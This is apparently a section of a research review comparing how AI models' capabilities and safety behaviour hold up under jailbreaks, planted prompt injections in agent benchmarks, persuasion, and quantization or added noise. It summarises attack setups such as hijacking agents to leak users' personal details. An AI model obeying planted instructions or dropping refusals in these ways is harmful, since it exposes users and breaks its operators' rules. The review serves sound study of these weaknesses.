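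Accuracy and reliability have different scales, so the size of the lag means little. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, and a score of 0.82 leaves little room for improvement. The individual results are more informative. They show that newer agents solve many more tasks but may still fail a task they have just solved.

The team also found that the agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file on the test system and on public websites. It has since closed the routes it discovered. An agent that copies an answer will give the same one however the question is worded, so a leak can make the agent look more robust, as well as more accurate, than it is.

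Rabanser and colleagues scored safety separately, by having a language model check whether the agents broke rules. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong amount of money, such as too large a refund. A wrong number on an algebra test would count as a capability failure.

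## The same attack on correct answers and on policy compliance

To find out whether refusals are less robust than correct answers, researchers have to attack both in the same way. The best-known attempt is *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model that thinks for longer is harder to attack. The OpenAI team used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still the fullest of its kind.

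### Arithmetic, clear rules and harmful requests

Zaremba and colleagues plotted attack success against both the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts, and the computation the model spent on thinking. This adds the defender's computation to the risk-compute curves described earlier. They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

In the arithmetic tests, the model received a sum or product of two-digit numbers, or a problem from MATH, and a marked block of text it was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything inside the block but couldn't change the problem. The attacker had three possible goals: to make the model answer 42, give the right answer plus one, or give the right answer times seven.

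For harmful requests, the attacker started from a forbidden request in the StrongREJECT benchmark and could send the model any message. Two more tasks used clearer rules. One came from OpenAI's internal tests of its rules for model behavior. The other was a browsing task in which a web page contained both the answer to a factual question and planted instructions.

| Task | What the attacker could write | Attacker's goal | Effect of more thinking on attack success |
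|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and MATH | A block the model should ignore | One particular wrong answer | Fell toward zero |
| Web browsing | Instructions on a web page | The output "COMPROMISED" | Fell to zero in most settings |
| Clear behavior rules | The whole message | A breach of the rule | Fell |
| Harmful requests, automated attacker | The whole message | A response the grader marks as harmful | Little change |

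One attack filled the prompt with examples of a model giving the attacker's preferred answer. For any fixed number of examples, the attack's success on arithmetic approached zero as the model thought for longer. But with the times-seven goal, it failed when the model barely thought, worked when the model thought a little more, and failed again when the model thought for longer. The team believes the model needed some computation just to follow the attacker's pattern, so a model can resist an attack because it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants.

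The automated attacker was another reasoning model, which was told how each attempt had failed and then wrote a new one, up to 25 times. Its attacks on arithmetic also succeeded less often when the target model thought longer. When it tried to get the target to comply with harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target thought. At face value, these results support the claim that thinking protects correct answers but not refusals.

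Refusals improved under other attacks, though. The team tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These scores rose almost steadily with more thinking.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. They didn't know which of five levels of thinking the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between averaged 15.6 to 16.8, with no clear trend. When the team replayed successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

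If every attempt had the same chance of success, these averages imply one-attempt rates of about 9% and 4%. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the difference is barely larger than chance could produce. Thinking probably strengthened refusals against people, but the success rate stayed well above zero.

### The ambiguity explanation

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result on harmful requests to vague policies and an ill-matched grader rather than to weak refusals. Many of the requests are for information that has both good and bad uses, and the automated attacker usually tried early on to remove the bad intent. The grader then compared the model's response with the original forbidden request instead of the message the model had received. An attack could therefore count as a success when the model had properly answered an innocent question. In arithmetic, this would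 be like letting the attacker replace 74 + 98 with 40 + 2 and then marking 42 as wrong.

A related test illustrates the vagueness. The researchers changed requests to the past tense, so that a question about how to plagiarize without getting caught became one about how people had done so. The model described some common methods, and the grader marked the answer as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illicit in it.

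The best evidence for their explanation is the test of clear behavior rules, where more thinking helped even though the attacker could also write the whole message. The human test is less favorable. Expert judges decided which attacks had worked, so the automated grader can't explain why the success rate only halved. But people were applying vague policies, and the team acknowledges that human evaluators often disagree about such cases.

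The explanation leaves out another difference. The arithmetic prompt included the rule to ignore the marked block, but the model had to remember the policy on harmful requests from its training. Thinking may help more when the model can reread the rule in the prompt.

The arithmetic tests also measure little of a model's arithmetic ability. A model that can add 74 and 98 but answers 42 has failed at policy compliance, because it obeyed text it was told to ignore. The team itself describes the tests this way. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a clear rule with a vague one than to comparing capability with safety. Attacks that reword a mathematics problem are a better test of competence because they leave the model no order to disobey.

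Researchers could test the ambiguity explanation with little effort by having people who know the policy review the automated attacker's successes and judge whether each response was allowed, given the message that the model received. The explanation would hold if most of the responses were allowed, but if most were real breaches, refusal would be the weaker behavior in this experiment.

A new experiment could separately vary whether the rule is precise, whether the prompt states it, and whether the attacker can rewrite the request. The precise rule could be never to reveal the recipe for a particular cake, and a program could check compliance by looking for the ingredients. If ambiguity is the cause, more thinking should tend to make attacks on this rule fail, even when the attacker writes the whole message. It should help much less on arithmetic with a vague rule, such as "round the answer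 sensibly".

Some evidence suggests that agents are easier to hijack when the user's request is vague. *AgentDojo*, a benchmark described below, plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for such tasks. In a banking setting, its attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user's request was fully specified and 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open. A vague safety policy may have a different effect from a vague user request.

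### Later tests of thinking time

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole OpenAI experiment on a 2026 frontier model, but other teams have checked parts of it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models, cutting short or prolonging their thinking to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. As thinking lengthened over this range, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret to about 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests throughout.

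The split matches OpenAI's, and Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as a reason. Their test has the same weakness. The prompts told the models to ignore planted instructions and keep the secret, and they credit those directions for the gains. The harmful requests used no jailbreak, so the flat line describes ordinary refusal, not refusal under attack.

Longer thinking can also do harm. Wu and colleagues counted how often malicious content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, where an attacker might be able to read it. By that count, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as thinking increased. Every extra token is another chance for malicious content to appear, so this measure resembles a k-attempt rate. Malicious content in the reasoning matters when it reveals secrets or dangerous instructions, but less for hijacking, where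 the attacker usually needs to change the final output. When the team allowed models to call tools while thinking, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance fell from 100% to about 87%.

The most serious challenge concerns a capability, object recognition. OpenAI's team had also asked a version of o1 to name the objects in photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate was 46% and fell only to 39% at the highest level of thinking. Some of this small gain may come from better recognition in general, because accuracy on the unaltered photographs rose too.

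Naming an object involves no vague policy, yet the attack success rate stayed well above zero. So ambiguity can't be the only reason that thinking sometimes fails to help, and the problem extends beyond refusals. McDonald and colleagues propose that thinking helps only when a model can already make some sense of the altered input. When they retrained the image-processing part of an open model on altered images, extra thinking improved its accuracy under attack much more than before. If they are right, how far the attack is from the training data matters more than whether it targets a capability or a safety behavior.

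Two results make thinking look even less dependable. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measures how much of an agent's decision to obey or resist a planted instruction is already settled when the agent reads it. Turning thinking on lowered that share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so more of the decision is made during reasoning, when it could go either way. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning thinking on made the model Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly every setting.

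### Classification and refusal across model sizes

Larger models are more capable, so they might be expected to be better at maintaining both correct answers and policy compliance under attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by applying the same attacks to ordinary judgments and to refusals. Gleave's talk presented early results from this FAR.AI team's work. The full study covers Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

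The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input, chosen at random or by a search. There were six yes-or-no tasks:

- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review is positive;
- which of two conversations is more helpful;
- which of two conversations is more harmless;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer.

For refusal, the team used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o as the judge. For both kinds of behavior, it counted only items that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so the attack success rate is the share of those items that the model got wrong under attack.

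Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. With gradient search, the attack success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. Size made no difference on word length, and a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on spam than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

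Refusal improved with each increase in model size, the opposite of what we would expect if safety lagged behind capability. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models they tested for refusal had safety training, while the classifiers had no training against attacks. The size trend for refusal is also a little uncertain. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%, so the requests left to attack differed between models.

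The results can't be used to rank refusal against the other tasks, because the team deliberately used stronger attacks on some tasks than on others to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. The trend with model size is still meaningful within each task. However, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the team's earlier account, reports that a different random seed or a slightly different stage of training can affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

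As in Gleave's early results, training on attacked examples improved robustness far more than size alone. On several classification tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. Gleave had said that each doubling of this training roughly doubled the computation attackers needed, but in the full study attackers' computation less than doubled at every model size.

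The protection was also narrow. Pythia models that had learned to resist strings at the end of an email were only slightly better at resisting strings at the beginning. KataGo's defenses had similarly failed against variations on a known attack.

Results from a different attack suggest that larger models can be less robust, both in answering correctly and in complying with policy. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers inserted short, irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning. Larger models recovered no better than smaller ones on ordinary questions, and sometimes worse. When the researchers used the method as a jailbreak, the smallest model in each family resisted best.

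### Arguing a model out of its answer

The most direct comparison uses persuasion. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and safety questions in which one option was the safe answer. Whenever a model chose correctly, a simulated user insisted over three turns that a particular wrong option was right. The user had the same seven approaches for both kinds of question, ranging from bare repetition to appeals to evidence, authority or emotion. The team measured how many right answers became wrong.

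| Model | Right at first, knowledge | Right at first, safety | Flipped, knowledge | Flipped, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 85.2% | 51.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5% | 74.6% | 85.8% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 72.0% | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| Average of nine models | 38.9% | 70.4% | 79.3% | 52.2% |

Safety answers held up better on all nine models. The test meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison: the format, number of turns and kinds of argument match, answers are graded against a key, and only answers that were initially right count.

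However, the models started out far less accurate on the MMLU-Pro questions than on the safety questions, so they probably gave many of their right answers with low confidence. Easier knowledge questions might have held up as well as the safety questions did. Models were also less likely to change their safety answers in general, accepting only 54% of valid corrections to them, compared with 93% for their knowledge answers. Finally, picking the safe option in a quiz only shows that a model can judge what is safe, and the same model might still comply with a harmful request.

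The team also gave both behaviors the same extra training, which is rare. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to rebut false claims, using examples from both sets of questions. Flips fell from 97% to 7% on knowledge and from 94% to under 1% on safety. After this training, the model also rejected most valid corrections. Against this one attack, the training worked at least as well for safety answers as for factual ones.

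### Agents with two scores

An attack on an agent can make it fail the user's task, carry out the attacker's task, or both. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that records all of these. It has 97 user tasks in simulated workplace, messaging, travel and banking software, which the team combined with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Programs check the state of the software afterwards, so no judge is needed. Three scores result:

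- benign utility, the share of user tasks done without an attack;
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent does the user's task and nothing the attacker wants;
- targeted attack success rate, the share in which the attacker's goal is met.

Most of the models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. In one series of tests, attackers who knew the user's and the model's names achieved their goal against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The two measures overlap, because a case in which the agent is hijacked can't count as a success for the user.

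More capable models were often easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a weak agent may fall for an injection and then fail at the attacker's task. One attack goal was to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and agents often completed only half of it. Measuring the targeted attack success rate can therefore make an incompetent agent look safe, much as OpenAI's times-seven test did at very low levels of thinking.

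The newest large test suggests that attacks can damage an agent's work without taking it over. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 tasks involving code, files and servers, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in what the agent read. On average, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to a language-model judge, and 15.4% according to programmed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the attacker in only 8.4% of runs, but its task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. Even if every hijacked run failed a task it would otherwise have completed, hijacking would explain only 8.4 of the 22.4 points lost.

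By this measure, Haiku's capability was less robust than its resistance to the attacker, since it lost about 30% of its original task success. But this compares a targeted failure with an untargeted one, and untargeted failures are usually easier to cause. The 75.0% baseline also rests on little data: 30 successes in 40 tasks, each run once undisturbed. Repeating the runs with harmless text in place of the attacker's would show how much of the loss came from the extra text alone.

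Small changes can also affect the two scores differently. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), researchers gave a harmless *AgentDojo* tool a threatening name. The success rate of attacks that required the tool changed by half a point, within the margin of error. Success at ordinary tasks varied more, although the agents still used the tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs.

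An agent can have a low attack success rate because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the instructions were incomplete. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could test its resistance properly. Filters can have a similar effect. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but cut the agent's success rate on tasks without attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks tailored to the defense still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

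At least one developer now reports both safety and capability scores under attack. The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a version of *AgentDojo* with 949 scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4.6 refines each attack up to six times. Fixed rules determine whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. This only partly measures capability under attack, because the attacker stops as soon as it has hijacked the agent and gains nothing by making the user's task fail. A matched test would give a second attacker the same six attempts and the sole aim of making that task fail.

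## The same accidental disturbance applied to both

An attacker wants a particular failure, so the result of an attack reflects the attacker's aims as well as the model's weaknesses. Accidental disturbances don't have this bias. The most common one is quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers at lower precision, for example with 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. Since 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, the software rounds each number to one of them. This adds small errors throughout the model's computation, and normally nobody chooses them to weaken refusals or algebra.

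### Rounding the stored context

Most quantization rounds a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the KV cache instead. This cache stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token in the conversation, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. In long conversations, the cache takes up a great deal of memory.

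They tested eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on five collections containing 1,894 prompts in total. The main safety test was AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A classifier called WildGuard labeled each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The main score, the conditional flip rate for refusals, is the share of a model's original refusals that became compliance after rounding.

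For capability they relied mostly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model with a perplexity of 5 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, before and after | Refusals lost | Requests refused, before and after |
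|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.2, 5.4 | 15.2% | 63.1%, 61.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 3.7, 4.1 | 10.6% | 72.7%, 72.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 5.3, 6.7 | 20.1% | 91.9%, 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 6.4, 31 | 1.7% | 93.1%, 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 6.9, 62 | 51.6% | 93.8%, 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.5, 44,985 | 90.3% | 99.0%, 10.0% |

Xu and colleagues give the most emphasis to Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A company that watched only perplexity would have missed the drop in refusals. Llama 3.1's perplexity nearly quintupled, but it lost hardly any refusals. Qwen2.5-7B got worse on both measures.

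The last column makes the Mistral result much less alarming. The percentages imply that Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests at full precision. After rounding, it complied with 50 of those but refused 44 others it had previously fulfilled, so total refusals fell by six. Mixtral lost about 40 refusals and gained about 40. Rounding changed which harmful requests these two models would fulfill much more than it changed the total. Readers need the recovery rate as well as the conditional flip rate to distinguish this kind of reshuffling from a real loss of safety.

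Yi-1.5-9B better illustrates Xu and colleagues' concern. Its overall refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points, while its perplexity rose by a fairly modest 26%. The refusal rates of DeepSeek and Qwen fell much further, but only at settings where perplexity rose at least ninefold.

Llama's resistance is also less impressive than it looks, because the damaged model kept most of its refusals partly by refusing more requests of all kinds. At 3 bits, it refused 30.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6% at full precision. XSTest is a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, plus some unsafe ones for contrast. On HarmBench, the 3-bit model lost 12% of its refusals and started refusing about 55% of the requests that it had previously fulfilled.

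The Qwen labels are strange. The classifier labeled the 4-bit model as refusing 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Two people who checked a sample of responses to harmful requests agreed with the classifier, so the compliance may be real. But a model with a perplexity of 45,000 barely works as a language model, so it would be odd to call this a failure of safety in particular.

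The effect also occurs outside simulations. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache in a common 8-bit format. The model stopped refusing 30 of the 99 requests it had otherwise refused. With a slightly more precise 8-bit format, it stopped refusing 7.

### The idea that refusal rests on a few directions

At each layer, a model represents each token as thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues start from earlier findings that refusal depends on only a few directions in that space. Predicting ordinary text uses the whole space. Rounding adds noise in every direction, so if the signal along the refusal directions is weak, the noise can obscure it while the rest of the computation still works.

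They express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR(refusal) = α · SNR(whole space),

where α is the average strength of the signal per dimension along the refusal directions, divided by the average per dimension overall. An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would make refusal 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the space as a whole. That range would explain why Mistral's refusals changed at a nearly constant perplexity, but fitting the result is weaker evidence than measuring α independently.

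Whether the noise affects refusal depends on how the software rounds. Each number in a key or value is a channel, and a few channels vary far more than the others. Suppose the software uses one scale for all channels, and the widest channel spans 150 units. With 4 bits, the scale has 15 steps of 10 units each, so a channel that spans only 6 units is rounded to one or two values. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of 0.4 units. Separate scales should therefore restore refusal if it depends on channels that vary little, but make little difference if it depends on the ones that vary most.

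Some repairs prevented most of the lost refusals. In Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut the lost refusals from 92% to under 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer to 3 bits flipped 69% of refusals on a small test set. Keeping that model's first two layers at full precision reduced the AdvBench losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%.

These repairs locate the damage, but they don't show that the damaged part is specific to refusal. Everything later in the model depends on the first layer, and Qwen's perplexity got much worse when its refusals collapsed. A stronger test would be to repair the first layers and see whether refusals return without the other abilities. The argument about weak signals would also apply to any ability that depends on a few directions, which may include many capabilities.

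Studies of rounded weights give the idea less support. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared the refusal direction before and after compression. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every compressed model, including those that had largely stopped refusing. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) measured how far compression moved two models along that direction. The movement had the expected sign in both, but some compressed versions moved about as far without any change in behavior.

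### Answers flip too

Comparing refusal flips with perplexity is unfair because a flip is a change in a single response, while perplexity is an average over many tokens. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that models gave to each token before and after compression. The changes looked like symmetric noise. If one token's log-probability rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.5, perplexity stays the same, although the model behaves differently in both places.

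Accuracy similarly hides changes in individual answers. When Dutta and colleagues compressed models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, they also counted the share of originally right answers that changed, which is the direct counterpart of the share of refusals lost. With one common 4-bit method, that share was 12.8% for Llama 2 7B, 10.3% for Yi 6B and 5.0% for Llama 2 70B. When they pruned weights or removed whole layers, the number of switched answers also kept increasing while accuracy barely changed.

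Mistral's 15.2% no longer stands out much next to these figures, and Mistral was one of the worst cases. With a 4-bit cache, eight of the eleven models that Xu and colleagues tested lost less than 6% of their refusals on AdvBench. The two studies used different models and rounded different things, so comparing them can't show which behavior is more robust. But the apparent contrast between a 15% loss of safety and a 3% loss of capability came largely from the choice of units.

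Accuracy stays level even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's favorite option and the runner-up. On MMLU the margin averaged between 0.72 and 0.82 for right answers and between 0.36 and 0.49 for wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, and some of them change to the right option. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes similar earlier evidence that compression mostly hurts on items where the full model already lacked confidence.

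Margins would also explain much of the pattern in refusals. Mistral and Mixtral refused the smallest shares of AdvBench requests at full precision, 63% and 73%, and apart from Qwen2.5-7B they lost the largest shares of their refusals at 4 bits. Gemma, the larger Qwen and Mistral-Small each refused at least 98% of requests and lost at most 0.2% of their refusals. A model that refuses only about two thirds of plainly harmful requests was probably close to complying with many of those it refused. If so, the refusals that flipped at 4 bits were weak ones, as Dutta and colleagues found with answers.

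Xu and colleagues also found a case where capability degraded before safety. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 541 prompts from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows formatting instructions that a program can check. With an 8-bit cache, the model failed 23.1% of the prompts it had passed at full precision but lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals. At 6 bits, it failed 77.4% of those prompts and lost about 28% of its refusals (5 of 18) on a small set of plain harmful requests. By 4 bits, both behaviors had collapsed.

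This is one of the few comparisons here that use the same model, disturbance and unit, but it isn't fully matched. Qwen initially passed only 69.5% of the IFEval prompts, against a refusal rate of 99%, so many of its passes were probably narrow. The uncompressed model also scored 64.0% when Xu and colleagues reran it in a new session, so some of the 23.1% that flipped might have done so without any rounding.

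### Rounding the weights

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared capability and safety under compressed weights by testing Qwen3-4B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with 300 items in each test. They found no convincing gap between the two on multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points on three general tests. On three tests of bias, truthfulness and ethics, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 5.4.

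They found what they call jagged robustness when the model had to write its own answers. A language model judged the responses.

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | Points worse | Standard errors | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines deceptive requests | 57.3% | 46.3% | 11.0 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| Helps with ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 57.7% | 8.3 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| Refuses unsafe requests | 85.3% | 81.0% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
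| Follows precise instructions | 83.3% | 82.3% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

The table offers little support for Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards are particularly susceptible to compression. The largest safety loss exceeds the largest capability loss by 2.7 points, which is less than half the standard error of that difference. The loss of refusals is within the range that chance would produce. (The standard errors are calculated as if the two runs were independent samples, but both runs used the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably be somewhat more precise.) In log-odds, the top three rows are close together, and only instruction-following differs, because it held up well.

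The loss of refusals is more believable because it also appeared in another experiment, where the team ran 426 prompts from the same refusal benchmark with a different judge. Compliance with unsafe requests rose from 35.9% to 44.1% at 4 bits, a change of about 2.5 standard errors. The loss is real, but it is almost exactly the same size as the loss in ordinary helpfulness. With AWQ, a different compression method, the model followed instructions less often and refused unsafe requests slightly more often.

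The smaller Qwen3-1.7B broke down more generally at 4 bits. Its score on a coding test fell by 78%, from 41.5% to 9.2%, and its refusal rate fell by 48%, from 43.3% to 22.4%. Many of its responses became repetitive loops. By a simple count of repeated phrases, 42% of its responses to unsafe requests were incoherent, up from 3%, so some of the apparent compliance may have been nonsense.

The same small model lost at most 5.2 points on multiple-choice tests, but 19 points on a knowledge test where it had to write out its answers. Picking an option takes a single judgment, whereas in a written answer each error can lead to more errors later. Measuring refusal in free text and capability by multiple choice will therefore tend to make safety look more fragile than capability, whether or not it is.

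Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of models and compression settings and found nine in which refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed level or improved. These are net losses, so reshuffling can't account for them. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B.

The comparison's weak part is its measure of quality. It includes BERTScore, which compares a response with a reference text, and the worst Llama version improved on it by 8.5 points. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model much better, so the higher score probably reflects a change in style or length. A test of coding or algebra would have been a better measure.

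Two compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of the nine cases of damage. Across 22 versions in the popular GGUF format, at nominal precisions from 4 to 8 bits, the refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points. Even the same method can give different results. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 points of refusal on plain harmful requests. Kaya used different software to make an AWQ version of the same model, and its compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by only one point, well within the margin of error. The two tests also used different prompts, but "4-bit" is too vague a description of a disturbance to support general claims about safety.

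A newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, resisted compression much better. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that the model refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every precision, even when its weights took up little more than one bit each. Its accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 95.2% to 87.7% at the lowest precision, so refusal was more robust than accuracy. But bias in the model's free writing increased at moderate compression, before accuracy had fallen. A test of refusals alone would have missed this change in safety behavior.

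Refusals also flip in both directions when researchers compress weights. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six models 100 harmful prompts each. When the weights were compressed to 4 bits, 80 of the 600 outcomes changed, 34 from refusal to compliance and 46 from compliance to refusal. When the researchers instead pruned the models by setting the smallest fifth of the weights to zero, 44 outcomes changed to compliance and 40 to refusal. They detected refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", so they would have counted a helpful answer that came with a warning as a refusal. Still, the near balance matches what Dutta and colleagues saw in ordinary answers.

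### Random noise

Random noise is a cleaner disturbance than rounding, whose errors follow a pattern that depends on the model and the software. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, and separately to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They also rounded the model in two ways. For each version, they measured average accuracy on eleven standard tasks and the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response, using more than one judge to identify harmful responses.

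| Disturbance | Task accuracy | Harmful responses, HarmBench judge | Harmful responses, Llama Guard | Fall in log-odds, accuracy | Fall in log-odds, safety (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | | |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 0.11 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 0.50 | 1.06, 1.87 |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 0.34 | 0.52, 1.15 |
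| Activation noise, 10% level | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 0.47 | 1.06, 1.88 |

This is the best evidence in the compression and noise studies that safety is more fragile than capability. Both were measured on the same model under the same disturbance, and safety fell further in every row, whichever judge graded the responses. With 4-bit weights, harmful responses doubled while accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

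The size of the gap is much less certain. Standard accuracy tests are usually multiple choice, which probably makes capability look steadier than it would in free text, and guessing raises the scores. If guessing would earn 35%, for example, rescaling accuracy to run from 35% to 100% would increase its drop under the strongest weight noise from 0.34 to 0.49, nearly the same as the HarmBench judge's 0.52. In the other three rows, the gap would shrink but remain.

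The choice of judge matters as much. Under even stronger activation noise, Llama Guard marked 62.7% of the responses as harmful and the HarmBench judge only 23.3%. The HarmBench figure is slightly lower than in the previous row, even though the model was more damaged. The HarmBench judge may not have counted garbled answers that Llama Guard still marked as harmful.

Some of the gap also seems to reflect how much safety training the model had received. Liu and colleagues gave the same model 100 more steps of safety training. With 4-bit weights and activations, its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 25.7% to 14.7%, and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points. A short final stage of training that tried small random changes to the weights brought the rate down to 12.3%.

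Kaya tested whether the size of a disturbance alone is enough to weaken refusal. For two small models, Kaya took the errors from 4-bit rounding and made six random disturbances of the same size, some by shuffling the errors and some by drawing new noise. If refusal were fragile in general, all of them should have weakened it. On average, they changed the compliance rate by 0.4 percentage points in one model and −1.1 in the other, and neither change differs reliably from zero.

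The real rounding errors affected two models in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply more often when Kaya supplied the first few words, in 24.2% of cases instead of 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts instead of 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A third model showed no significant change. Both effects grew when Kaya doubled the errors and seemed to reverse, though less clearly, when Kaya reversed the errors' signs.

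Kaya also measured a baseline using a very small disturbance, rounding to 8 bits. This left the models' predictions of ordinary text nearly unchanged, but 3% to 10% of the safety labels changed when Kaya supplied the start of the reply. The overall rate moved by no more than 1.2 points. A flip rate of a few percent is therefore close to what this kind of test produces with almost no disturbance.

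Liu and Kaya tested different amounts of random noise, and their results seem to disagree. Even Liu's mildest weight noise was stronger than Kaya's, judging roughly by how much each disturbance hurt text prediction. Both results would make sense if weak noise mainly changes which requests a model refuses, while strong noise reduces how many it refuses. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy, with individual answers changing well before the average fell. It is still unclear whether refusals start to decline at a lower level of noise than the quality of comparable written answers does. Testing this would require raising the noise gradually and measuring both.

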